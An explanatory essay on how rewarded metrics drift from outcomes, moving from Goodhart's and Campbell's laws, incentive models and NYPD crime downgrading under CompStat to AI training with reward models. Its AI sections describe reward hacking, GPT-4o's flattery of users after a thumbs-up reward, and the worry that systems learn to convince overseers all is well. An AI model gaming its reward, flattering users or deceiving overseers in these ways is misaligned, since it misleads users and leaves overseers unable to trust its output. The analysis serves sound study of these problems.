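# When institutions manage the reported number instead of the outcome, and what this says about AI oversight

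## Measures, targets and outcomes

Large organisations often judge their members by numbers. A ministry cannot watch every lesson or every operation, so it counts exam passes or days on a waiting list, and pays, promotes or dismisses people according to the count. This works as long as the count tracks the outcome the ministry cares about. Police forces, Soviet enterprises, schools and hospitals have all found ways to improve the count without improving the outcome. Researchers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about a similar problem, because developers train AI systems with numerical rewards.

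In a hypothetical example, a police chief tells a precinct commander to reduce recorded burglaries from last year's 400 to 360. She can send out more patrols when burglars are most active and hope to prevent some break-ins, or she can have her desk officers record fewer of them. Either can lower the reported number, but the second is cheaper and more certain because it depends on her own officers rather than on the burglars.

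The outcome is what the chief wants to change in the world, here the number of burgled homes. The metric is the reported number that stands in for it, here recorded burglaries. A target is a level of the metric that carries reward or punishment, here 360 recorded burglaries. The chief is the overseer, meaning anyone who judges performance by the metric, whether a planner, a ministry, or the people and programs that grade an AI system. Gaming means improving the metric in ways that do not improve the outcome, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006), a study of targets in the English health service, uses "gaming" a little more widely, to include letting work slide where no target applies.

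### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two "laws" from the 1970s describe what happens to a metric under this kind of pressure. People now use them almost interchangeably, but they were originally claims about different things.

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, worked on estimating how much money the British would want to hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, which suggested that the Bank could steer the money supply through interest rates instead of direct limits on bank lending, and in 1971 it changed its policy accordingly. Goodhart (1997) recalled in *Whither Now?* that the relationship broke down within a couple of years. Broad money (roughly, cash plus bank deposits, including those that earn interest) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than incomes and interest rates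 could explain. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the growth to the new regime, under which banks competed so hard for deposits that some customers could arguably profit by borrowing money and depositing it straight back.

Goodhart also noticed a pattern abroad. Estimates like his went wrong in most developed countries in those years, and they almost always failed worst for whichever definition of money the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He turned this into a "jocular footnote" for a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists his paper as the first to refer to the law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, in which any pattern that people observe in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". (By 1997 he remembered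 it without the "tend to".) A correlation that had held under the old rules stopped holding when banks and their customers responded to new ones, and nobody needed to cheat for that to happen.

Goodhart did not write the best-known version of his law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", which is easier to remember than his original and much broader. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, credits it to Marilyn Strathern, an anthropologist writing in 1997 about audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) adds that she was following Keith Hoskin, who had discussed the law a year earlier.

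Campbell's law describes how people respond when an indicator is used to make decisions. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, studied how to find out whether social programmes work, when governments were beginning to act on social indicators such as the unemployment rate. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) wrote that the more people rely on a numerical social indicator to make decisions, the more it will come under "corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" that it was meant to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, more than a year before the Sydney conference, and Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that he arguably came first.

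Campbell was more cautious about this principle than his later admirers are. He called it a pair of "pessimistic laws (at least for the U.S. scene)" and admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In one of his better examples, people in Chicago trusted the census but suspected the vote count, even though the vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had hardly any. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs, money and power, which gave people a reason to tamper with them, whereas politicians had made no use of the census until recently.

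Campbell speaks of laws in the plural because both the number and the work it measures can be corrupted. Some American police departments were judged by the share of crimes they solved. He cites an example from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more of the precinct's unsolved burglaries, including, Skolnick believed, some he had not committed. Any false confessions inflated the figure for solved crimes, and the deal also gave the burglar the wrong sentence.

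Campbell's wording also treats the problem as a matter of degree, with the pressure on a measure growing the more it is used, whereas in the slogan a measure simply goes from good to bad. Any fair reading of the evidence on targets has to allow, as Campbell's wording does, that a target can do some good even while people game it.

### Four situations behind one good figure

Suppose the precinct reports 355 burglaries at the end of the year, which meets the chief's target. Bevan and Hood list four situations that an overseer cannot tell apart when the reported figures meet the target. Each of them could arise in the precinct, so the chief has learned less from the report than he may think.

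Perhaps officers patrolled more and better, burglars broke into 355 homes, down from 400 the year before, and no other police work got worse.

The precinct may have met the target by neglecting work that nobody measures. In this case, burglars again got into only 355 homes, but the commander staffed the extra patrols by taking officers off domestic violence calls, and the resulting harm doesn't appear in any figure the chief reads. Whether this counts as gaming depends on how broadly one defines the outcome, since the chief got fewer burglaries but may not have got a safer precinct.

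The precinct may have met its target in a way that defeats the target's purpose, which Bevan and Hood call "hitting the target and missing the point". Suppose burglaries rose to 410, but the commander now requires victims to bring a receipt for every stolen item to the station before a desk officer will open a file. Fifty-five victims give up, so the precinct records only 355 burglaries. Each of those records is true, and if the rules allow her to ask for receipts, nobody has broken a rule.

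Alternatively, the precinct missed the target and somebody altered the data. Victims reported all 410 break-ins, but officers entered 55 of them as vandalism or lost property. Recording a serious crime as a less serious one is called downgrading. Bevan and Hood group the exploitation of vague definitions with outright invention, which seems right because there is no sharp line between them. A forced door with nothing missing could honestly be recorded as attempted burglary or criminal damage, and an officer who picks criminal damage every time can do so without feeling dishonest.

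In all four situations the chief reads 355. He could tell more if he knew what sort of people worked for him. Bevan and Hood sort such people into types. "Saints" report their own failures unasked. "Honest triers" do not volunteer their failures, but they do not manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the overseer's aims but game the target when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those aims and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. An overseer rarely knows the mix, and it can change, because honest managers may start gaming when they see gamers rewarded.

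An audit measure would help the chief. This is a second measurement of the same outcome that carries no reward for the people measured. He could pay a survey firm to ask a random sample of households whether anyone had broken in. The sample would have to be large, because burglary is rare enough that he would learn almost nothing from a few hundred interviews. A good survey would expose both the receipts rule and the relabelled files, because in both cases 410 households were burgled. It would not expose the neglected domestic violence calls, because in that case burglary really did fall. To detect that neglect, he would have to measure the other police work too.

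Targets can also hold performance back even when nobody falsifies the records. If the chief bases next year's target on this year's result, a commander who could get burglaries down to 300 has good reason to stop near 355. This is called the ratchet effect. If the chief instead sets every precinct the same cut, results cluster at or just beyond the target because nobody gains by going further. This is called the threshold effect. Bevan and Hood point out that basing targets on past performance weakens the threshold effect but strengthens the ratchet effect, while a common target does the reverse.

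The Soviet term pripiski means fictitious output added to a report of plan fulfilment, which is a form of altered data. Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what pupils know, and it can happen without anyone altering a record.

### How developers train an AI system on a reward

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that produces text and whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. Developers first fit these values to an enormous quantity of existing text, then to examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a set of requests, some procedure gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the values slightly to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey,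 lists human judgements, the judgements of other AI systems, and programs that check the answer as the three sources of the score. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but developers fall back on human approval for answers it cannot easily check, such as advice to someone who is thinking of leaving a job.

They do this in a roundabout way. People look at two answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Nobody could afford to have people judge every answer that a model produces in training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the recorded preferences, and let it give out the scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out the usual assumption behind the fitting, which goes back to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score R(A) and answer B the score R(B), the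 probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, each should get half of the verdicts. If A leads by one point, it should get about 73 per cent, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores fit the verdicts they collected, and then train the chatbot to score highly.

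The reward is therefore a metric, like the burglary count. The outcome is something like honest and useful answers, and the overseers are the people who compare answers and the program that imitates them. There is usually no fixed target like 360, because every further point of reward counts. When the reward is based on human approval, it can differ from the outcome for two reasons. People may approve of an answer that is bad for them, and the reward model may mispredict what they would approve of. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the learned score as a proxy that developers estimate from a limited set of comparisons and that is then "optimized as if it were the objective".

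OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into the problem with rewarding approval in April 2025. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training of its model GPT-4o. OpenAI said the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days after release.

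AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well under its training or test signal without doing what its designers meant the signal to measure. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a small example in which a model for legal reasoning was trained on a reward for surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 scorings, that reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while what the experimenters logged as the true reward stayed flat, near zero. Because they had designed the reward around surface features, the result shows that the two numbers can diverge but is little evidence of how often developers cause this by accident.

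### From institutions to machines

Writers on AI also use Goodhart's and Campbell's laws. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) treats teaching to the test and reward hacking as cases of Goodhart's law. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) names two regimes after these laws. In the "Goodhart regime", a system moves effort towards whatever the evaluation covers, as the commander did when she took officers off domestic violence calls. In the "Campbell regime", the system degrades the evaluation itself, which is closer to relabelling the files. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures.

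A shared name, however, is not evidence that trained AI systems will do what police forces, factories, schools and hospitals did. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that such systems might learn to convince their overseers that things are fine when they are not. Whether the institutional record supports this concern depends largely on what caused the gaming. If a number, a reward and an overseer who sees little else were enough, the record bears directly on AI systems, because their developers have recreated those conditions. If gaming also required people who had careers to protect, feared dismissal and had colleagues willing to look away, we can learn much less from the record, because a model in training has none of these, except to the extent that it has picked up the corresponding habits from human writing.

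## Why rewarding a number can separate it from the outcome

Paying or promoting people by a number can stop it from tracking the outcome in at least three ways. People may shift their effort to whatever raises the number. An overseer who promotes the people with the best figures will tend to pick those whose figures contain large errors in their favour, even if nobody meant to mislead him. Honest people may start gaming the number after seeing others rewarded for it. The second of these doesn't depend on what anyone wants, so it could also affect a machine that has no desires.

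### Effort moves to what is paid

Economists used to model performance pay mostly as if each job had one task. An employer who cannot see how hard someone works pays for results, and because results depend partly on luck, the worker wants extra pay for bearing the risk. In such a model, an employer with a good measure and a worker who responds to money should pay by results. Yet many employers in that position pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this with a model in which the worker has more than one task.

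They took up a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Suppose a teacher divides her attention between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. If the school pays for scores, she may work harder, but she will also move attention from thinking to basic skills. The school cannot correct this by paying for thinking as well, because it has no measure of it. It can only pay less for scores. The rate of pay per point of score that leaves school and teacher best off between them is

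$$a = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

B₁ is the value to the school of a little more attention to basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more attention to thinking. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly each task gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it, and C₁₂ is how much harder one task gets when she gives more attention to the other. The teacher's dislike of risk, r, and the noise in the test scores, σ², are in the denominator, so a noisier test justifies weaker incentives.

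If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, C₁₂ is positive and the best rate of pay for scores falls. It can become negative if thinking matters enough to the school. But C₁₂ can also be negative, because a class that has mastered the basics may be easier to teach to think. In that case, the school should pay more for scores than it would otherwise. So the dispute over teachers' pay depends partly on whether teaching the basics makes it harder or easier to teach thinking, which can't be determined from the formula.

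Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a homeowner who hires a builder to remodel her home. She can check whether he finishes on time, but she cannot measure his courtesy or attention to detail, and without those the job is worth nothing to her. They assume that he likes his work up to a point and will do a certain amount for a flat fee, dividing his time as she asks. If she adds a bonus for speed, however small, he stops spending time on detail because every hour of it reduces his bonus. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. They think this is why home remodelling contracts seldom reward punctuality, while commercial construction contracts commonly do, since commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality more easily.

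The argument for weak incentives depends on people doing some useful work without them. If staff would otherwise do nothing, an employer gains little from paying a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer some evidence that fits their theory. Electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where they found individual sales hard to measure. Other explanations could also account for this correlation.

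An overseer can also change how tasks are divided into jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should put the easily measured tasks into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another, with weak ones. A police chief could give burglary to a separate squad that has no power to take officers off domestic violence calls. Rewarding that squad for its burglary figures would then carry less risk that officers would neglect other work, although the squad could still record burglaries as other crimes.

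Relabelling differs from neglect because it raises the metric without any police work. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that pay tied to something other than the employer's real objective will not, in general, produce the best incentives, even for a worker who does not mind risk. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a measure by its risk and its distortion. Distortion can do damage on its own. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, reviews models that leave out risk aversion and still produce what he calls "get what you pay for" problems.

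In a simple version of Baker's model, each action has a value f to the overseer and an effect g on the metric, per unit of effort. The worker dislikes effort e as much as losing e²/2 in pay, so each extra unit is harder than the last, and she earns b for every point on the metric. From any one action she gains b·g·e − e²/2, which is largest when e = b·g. That level of effort doesn't depend on f, so she works hardest at the actions that raise the metric most.

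Suppose the precinct commander can patrol or relabel files, and b = 1. Patrolling has f = 1 and g = 1. Relabelling has g = 2 because it lowers recorded burglary quickly. It has f = −0.5 because nobody investigates a burglary filed as lost property.

| Action | Value f | Metric effect g | Effort b·g | Change in metric | Change in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrolling | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
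| Relabelling | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | +4 | −1 |
| Total | | | | +5 | 0 |

The metric improves by 5, but the outcome does not improve. The commander collects 5 in pay for effort that cost her 2.5. She also patrols exactly as much as she would if relabelling were impossible, so a chief can confirm that the patrols are real without ruling out gaming.

The chief could respond by changing b. If he counts the outcome minus the cost of effort, the best b is the sum of f·g over all actions, divided by the sum of g². Without relabelling, the best b is 1. If relabelling had no effect on the outcome (f = 0), it would be 0.2. With f = −0.5 it is 0, and he should pay nothing for the number. If checks on the files then cut relabelling's effect on the metric from 2 to 0.5, the best b rises from 0 to 0.6, so spending on record checks also lets the chief use stronger incentives. The model covers a single period,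 so it leaves out the ratchet effect.

### Choosing the best figures favours error

Now suppose that nobody responds to the reward. Commanders do their work and fill in their forms as they always have, and the chief simply promotes the ones with the best figures. Let R be how much better than average a precinct's report is, V how much better than average its true performance is, and E the error in the report, so that R = V + E. Suppose that V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Manheim and Garrabrant use much the same model for their simplest variant of Goodhart's law. A standard result in statistics then gives the performance that the chief should expect behind a report:

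$$\text{expected } V \text{ given } R = R \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Here σ_V and σ_E are the standard deviations of true performance and error, which measure how widely each varies. A good report can come from good work or a lucky error, and the formula divides the reported difference from average between them in proportion to their variances (the squares of their standard deviations). If they vary equally, a precinct that reports 20 fewer burglaries than average probably had about 10 fewer. If error has three times the standard deviation of true performance, its variance is nine times as large, so the same report suggests about 2 fewer burglaries and an error of about 18.

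Promotion makes this worse because it selects only from the top of the list. Suppose that true performance has a standard deviation of 10 burglaries, error has a standard deviation of 30, and the chief promotes the commander with the best report out of 100. That report will typically be about 79 burglaries better than average, of which about 8 reflect true performance. If the chief could see true performance directly, he would typically find a commander about 25 better than average. Considering more candidates does not help much. The best report among 1,000 commanders would typically be about 102 better than average, with about 10 of that real, so ten times as many candidates gain him about 2 burglaries of true performance and 21 of error.

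The damage depends on where the error comes from. If the commander was promoted because of a lucky year, his figures will return toward their usual level the next year, and the chief can protect himself by averaging over several years. Averaging does not remove an error that comes from a recording habit. Some commanders may sincerely believe that a forced door with nothing missing is vandalism, and if the chief keeps promoting on the figures, more and more of his senior officers will hold that belief. Eventually the force undercounts burglaries, even though nobody decided to deceive him.

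John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that this problem is quite general. Choosing by an imperfect proxy, they say, creates pressure that makes the proxy worse, just as rewarding it does. The things being selected need not be human or conscious, as long as they have several ways of producing the proxy. A language model in training fits that description. Even if the chatbot wants nothing, training favours the answers that the reward model overrates along with the good ones.

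Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect regressional Goodhart and regard it as unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) illustrates it with basketball. Taller people tend to be better players, but among very tall people, the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest. Under the assumptions above, though, a better report always means better expected performance, so selecting on reports does not by itself make the outcome worse, even though the chief gets less than he expects.

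Extremal Goodhart, another variant in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, can make the problem worse. It occurs when a relationship that held in the ordinary range breaks down at extreme values. For example, an instrument may read wind speed well up to its design limit but too low beyond it, so its highest readings are a poor guide to damage. Similarly, a police chief should worry if a precinct that usually records about 400 burglaries suddenly records 50, because a count so far outside the usual range may be a poor guide to how many burglaries took place.

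In causal Goodhart, the overseer's own action breaks the link between the number and the outcome. Manheim gives the example of a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, so she awards marks for the number of questions. She will get more questions, but some will waste the class's time, because asking questions did not cause the learning.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose aims differ from the overseer's, such as the commander who relabels burglaries. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form the cobra effect, after a story they treat as doubtful, in which people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. John and colleagues, citing historical research, tell a similar story about Hanoi. In 1902 the French authorities there paid first for dead rats and then one cent for each tail. Residents brought in thousands of tails. Rats without tails began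 to appear in the streets, probably because catchers had let them go to breed, and some people farmed rats. When the bounty ended, the farmers released their rats and the population surged, so the bounty did more harm than good.

### Honest people learn what honesty costs

The commander in Baker's model is as willing to relabel files as to send out patrols if it pays enough, but many people would not be. Bevan and Hood base their types of provider, from saints to rational maniacs, on real cases in English health care. Their example of a saint is St George's Healthcare NHS Trust, which in 2000 twice drew attention to runs of bad results in its heart and lung transplant programme and stopped performing transplants before the government withdrew its status as a transplant centre.

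The example given of an honest trier is the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the 1990s, which did not try to conceal very high death rates among children who had heart surgery there. The official inquiry insisted that this was not a story of bad people. The case shows that people can report honestly and still do terrible work.

An example of reactive gaming came up in the 2005 election campaign, when a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, about a target that family doctors should see patients within 48 hours. In many places, patients could no longer book appointments more than 48 hours ahead. An example of a rational maniac is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998, and who seems to have been able to stop when he had reason to think he was under suspicion.

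Bevan and Hood argue that a government that relies on targets needs saints and honest triers to make up much of this mix, and needs the targets not to turn them into gamers. Otherwise, its metrics must cover so much of the job that gaming can't do much harm. They doubt that the mix will last, and compare honest people's drift into gaming, as they learn how honesty puts them at a disadvantage, to Gresham's law, the idea that bad money drives out good.

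Suppose, in the burglary example, that an honest commander finds relabelling four times as hard as a cynical one does, because it troubles her. With b = 1, she does 0.5 units of it instead of 2. Her metric rises by only 2, but the outcome improves by 0.75. Then she watches a cynical colleague report a rise of 5 and win promotion. If that wears down her reluctance until she finds relabelling as easy as he does, the rise in her metric grows from 2 to 5, and she appears to the chief to be improving, while the improvement in the outcome falls from 0.75 to 0.

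Each commander who underreports also puts more pressure on the others to do so. Suppose ten precincts each have 410 burglaries, but two commanders report 355. The chief congratulates those two and asks the other eight what went wrong. If three of the eight then report 355 as well, half the precincts are reporting the lower number, and the five commanders who still report 410 look like failures, although their work has not changed.

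Bevan and Hood say only that this may happen. They cite the economist Joseph Berliner, who thought the Soviet Union had gone through "heroic periods" when enough people told planners the truth for the plans to be realistic, though he considered such periods exceptional. The process also depends on people seeing others game the numbers and prosper. A chief who caught and demoted the first two commanders would discourage the other eight from gaming. A language model in training has no colleagues to watch, but training may have a similar result, because the algorithm makes honest answers less likely if they score lower than flattering ones.

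### When pursuing a metric does no harm

Rewarding a number does not always make things worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model to find out when it must do so. In the model, a person wants more of several features of the world, which compete for limited resources. She gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of these features, and the machine changes the world step by step towards the highest score it can reach.

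They prove that if this process settles, every feature missing from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could lower that feature slightly, spend the freed resources on something the objective includes, and score higher.

Their example is a system that recommends content on a website. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. If these start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6 each, total value is 18. As the system shifts resources, it may pass through a state where all four equal 5 and total value is 20, the highest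 possible. Anyone who evaluated it then would have judged it a success. But its score can still rise, so it continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the others are zero, which reduces total value to about 14.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell generalise this with a theorem that, under two conditions, fully pursuing any incomplete objective eventually pushes true value below any given level. The first condition, which they call compactness, is roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a world that is either impossible or worse than any chosen standard. The second is that some feature missing from the objective can fall low enough.

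In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the mathematics but thinks that compactness is the wrong test. He considers a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y, where the world's value is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. A machine told to maximise happiness alone drives beauty to zero and ends with a total value of about 4.25. That is a loss if the world began with 3 of each feature, a total of 6, but a gain if it began with 2 of each, a total of 4. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot distinguish harm from benefit. It also fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, although chasing a proxy can do harm in such a world.

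Neth instead proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some feature missing from the objective is above its floor today and every attainable world with that feature at its floor would be worse than today's. Fully optimizing the proxy then leaves people worse off than they started. A weaker condition, Minimal Balance, holds if the best attainable worlds all keep some missing feature above its floor. Fully optimizing the proxy then fails to reach any of those best worlds, but it may still be better than doing nothing, as it is for the world that began with 2 of each. If this carries over to public services, the same target could help a hospital that does everything badly and harm one that does most things well.

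The two papers suggest that an overseer can safely maximise a metric in some circumstances. One is when the metric covers whatever adds the most value for the resources it uses, however far it is maximised. In one of Neth's examples, x and y use the same resources but y is always worth twice as much, so maximising y alone also maximises total value. Another is when the machine cannot change the features outside the metric. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that every gain in a suitably chosen score is then a real gain. The separate burglary squad is a crude attempt to impose this restriction, which they admit is hard to arrange when nobody can list those features.

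An overseer can also keep changing the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to steady improvement if the overseer always rewards the features that currently add the most value for the resources they use, and if the machine does not change the world faster than he can react. Their proof also assumes that the machine gives up other features only to gain something in its objective. A machine that would destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in score is safe only if the overseer switches it off at once. Neth objects that this method requires the overseer to measure every feature, including those he left out of the objective because he could not measure them.

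These models assume that the score accurately measures the features it includes, so they describe neglect much better than they describe false records. One could add relabelling as a feature that raises the score but that nobody values. The result about missing features would still hold because, as Neth points out, it does not require people to value the features the objective includes. But the theorems describe where the process ends, not how quickly it gets there. John and colleagues stress that the gap between proxy and goal is often partial, because other pressures limit it. A police force or a hospital could spend years in the period when metric and outcome rise together.

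Neth advises pursuing the metric only until the outcome starts to get worse, then stopping to look for a better one. This requires much less knowledge than measuring everything, but the overseer must still know whether the outcome is rising or falling, which is hard to judge because harm can arrive late or have some other cause. The metric may keep improving long after the outcome has started to fall, so the overseer needs an audit measure.

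## Recording serious crimes as minor ones: police statistics under CompStat

In 1994 the New York City Police Department (NYPD) began holding regular meetings at which its leaders questioned precinct commanders about their crime figures. The department called the system CompStat, short for "compare statistics". Crime statistics had previously arrived three to six months late, so nobody could usefully ask a commander about last week's robberies. Under CompStat, staff compiled a book of each precinct's complaints and arrests for the week, month and year to date, and computers plotted the crimes on maps.

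*Expert Report of Eli B. Silverman, Ph.D. & John A. Eterno, Ph.D* describes how the meetings worked. At first the department held them twice a week before its senior officials, who ranked commanders by their figures and also judged their plans and how well they could explain them. Commanders judged inadequate often lost their posts. Silverman and Eterno were writing as experts for an officer who was suing the city, so their claims about CompStat's harms need more caution than their account of its procedures.

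A commander who can see that burglaries cluster on three streets can send patrols there, and CompStat's designers meant to give commanders the authority and resources to do so. Many other forces copied the system. In a 2011 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing research organisation, 79 per cent of the 166 member agencies that replied were using CompStat.

The meetings focused on index crimes, a short list of serious offences that includes murder, robbery, burglary and higher-value thefts. Commanders therefore had a reason to care whether a borderline offence was counted as an index crime.

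### One theft, from the call to the published total

Suppose someone in a New York café steals a bag from the back of a chair, with a laptop inside that its owner bought for $1,200 two years ago. Stealing property worth more than $1,000 is grand larceny, a felony that counts towards the total. Stealing something cheaper is usually petit larceny, a misdemeanour that does not. The theft can drop out of the figures at several points.

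When the owner of a stolen laptop calls the police, an officer has to decide whether to write a complaint report. If he tells her she must come to the station house to make one, she may not bother, since the laptop is gone anyway. One retired officer told researchers that complainants in New York were told they had to do this. In 2004 Robert Zink, then treasurer of the Patrolmen's Benevolent Association, a police union, described a harsher tactic, in which officers make victims "feel like criminals".

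If the officer does write a report, he has to put a value on the laptop. If the owner says $1,200 and the officer writes $700, which may even be a fair price for a two-year-old machine, the felony becomes a misdemeanour. The same retired officer recalled colleagues who "skewed" values to keep thefts below the felony threshold.

The officer also has to choose a category. Because the owner did not see anyone take the bag, the officer can record it as lost property. Officers can also record more serious crimes as lesser ones. An officer who retired in 2005 said that a commander might "suggest" that a burglary was a criminal trespass. Another, who retired in 2008, described a clear robbery that was recorded as two misdemeanours, a larceny and an assault. Somebody told him that it made no difference because the victim could not identify the robber.

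If the thief took three bags in the café, the police can also report the three thefts as one event, another of the methods Zink listed. After an officer has filed a report, detectives can change its category on a follow-up form.

Small losses at each point add up. Suppose 100 such thefts occur, and each of the first three points removes one in ten of the cases that reach it. Ten victims give up, officers undervalue nine of the remaining 90 laptops, and they file about eight of the other 81 as lost property. The precinct then records 73 grand larcenies, 27 per cent below the true number. An auditor who reads the files may find the undervalued laptops and the doubtful lost property, but not the ten thefts whose victims gave up, because those thefts have no files.

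### What retired officers reported

It is much harder to find out how often this happened. Retired officers are a useful source because they know the work and have less to fear than serving ones. *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014) reports on an anonymous survey emailed to 4,069 retired NYPD officers in March 2012. Of these, 1,962 (48 per cent) replied, and the analysis covers the 1,770 who had retired in 1981 or later and gave a usable date.

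The survey asked whether officers personally knew of anyone changing a crime report to make the numbers look better. It also asked how much pressure precinct staff had felt from managers, on a scale from 1 (least) to 10 (most).

| Year of retirement | Knew of changed reports | Pressure to reduce index crime | Pressure to downgrade index crime | Pressure to report accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
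| 1981–1993 | 30.3% | 4.46 | 3.77 | 5.25 |
| 1994–2001 | 34.5% | 5.45 | 4.16 | 5.75 |
| 2002–2012 | 55.5% | 6.36 | 5.63 | 5.28 |

Almost a third of the officers who retired before CompStat knew of changed reports, so the practice is older than the system. The share hardly rose during CompStat's first eight years, when officers also felt slightly more pressure to report accurately. It jumped in the last group to retire, who felt more pressure to cut and downgrade index crime and less pressure to be accurate. Eterno and colleagues suggest that as crime fell, producing a further drop each year became harder, and CompStat, which had begun well, became a system for "gaming numbers". Several of the retired officers gave a similar explanation.

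Part of that jump may come from the survey's instructions, which limited everyone who had retired in 1994 or later to describing what they had seen since 1994. Someone who retired in 2010 therefore had sixteen years to report on, compared with four for someone who retired in 1998, and so had more chances to come across at least one changed report. This difference in years cannot explain the gap between the first group and the last, because the first group could draw on whole careers, although some of its members had to recall events from decades earlier.

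The survey is also weak evidence of how many reports officers changed. An officer who learned of one altered theft report in twenty years would answer yes. In the last group, 245 of the 860 who answered, or 28 per cent, knew of five or more instances, but those could be a tiny fraction of the crimes a precinct handled. Eterno and colleagues think it very unlikely that many officers described the same incident, because the officers had worked in many different commands, but they concede that some of this knowledge could be second-hand.

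Each extra point of reported pressure to downgrade crimes was associated with 36 per cent higher odds that an officer knew of changed reports, after controlling for the other survey answers. Rank, race, sex and education made no significant difference. But each officer reported both the pressure and the manipulation, so someone who had left the force angry might have exaggerated both.

Eterno and Silverman's earlier survey, in 2008, covered retired officers ranked captain or above, who had been answerable for the figures. Of its 491 respondents, 160 knew of changes to crime reports. Just over half of these called the changes highly unethical, and another quarter called them moderately unethical. Police often have good reason to correct a report, and the rest evidently saw less wrong with the changes.

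### The Schoolcraft recordings and the 2013 review

The evidence from one precinct is stronger. Adrian Schoolcraft, an officer in the 81st Precinct, secretly recorded his supervisors. At a roll call on 12 October 2009, one of them complained that robberies had been "popping up" and told the officers that if a victim did not want to go back to see the detectives, "then there is no 61 taken", meaning no complaint report. A victim who has to go to work instead has still been robbed, and Silverman and Eterno say that the order broke the department's own guidelines.

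According to Silverman and Eterno, the department's Quality Assurance Division confirmed nearly all of Schoolcraft's allegations in a June 2010 report, but the public did not learn of it until the reporter Graham Rayman uncovered it in 2012. By the time the division finished its investigation, police had taken Schoolcraft from his apartment to a mental hospital, where he spent six days. The duty captain's report cited an ambulance officer's judgement that he was behaving irrationally. Silverman and Eterno, who were experts for Schoolcraft's side, regard the hospitalisation as retaliation.

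The findings about one precinct do not show what happened in New York's other 75. In January 2011 the police commissioner, Raymond Kelly, appointed three former federal prosecutors, the Crime Reporting Review Committee, to examine how the department audited its crime reports. Their report came out in April 2013, two years late. They reviewed the audit system but did not re-examine the crime reports themselves.

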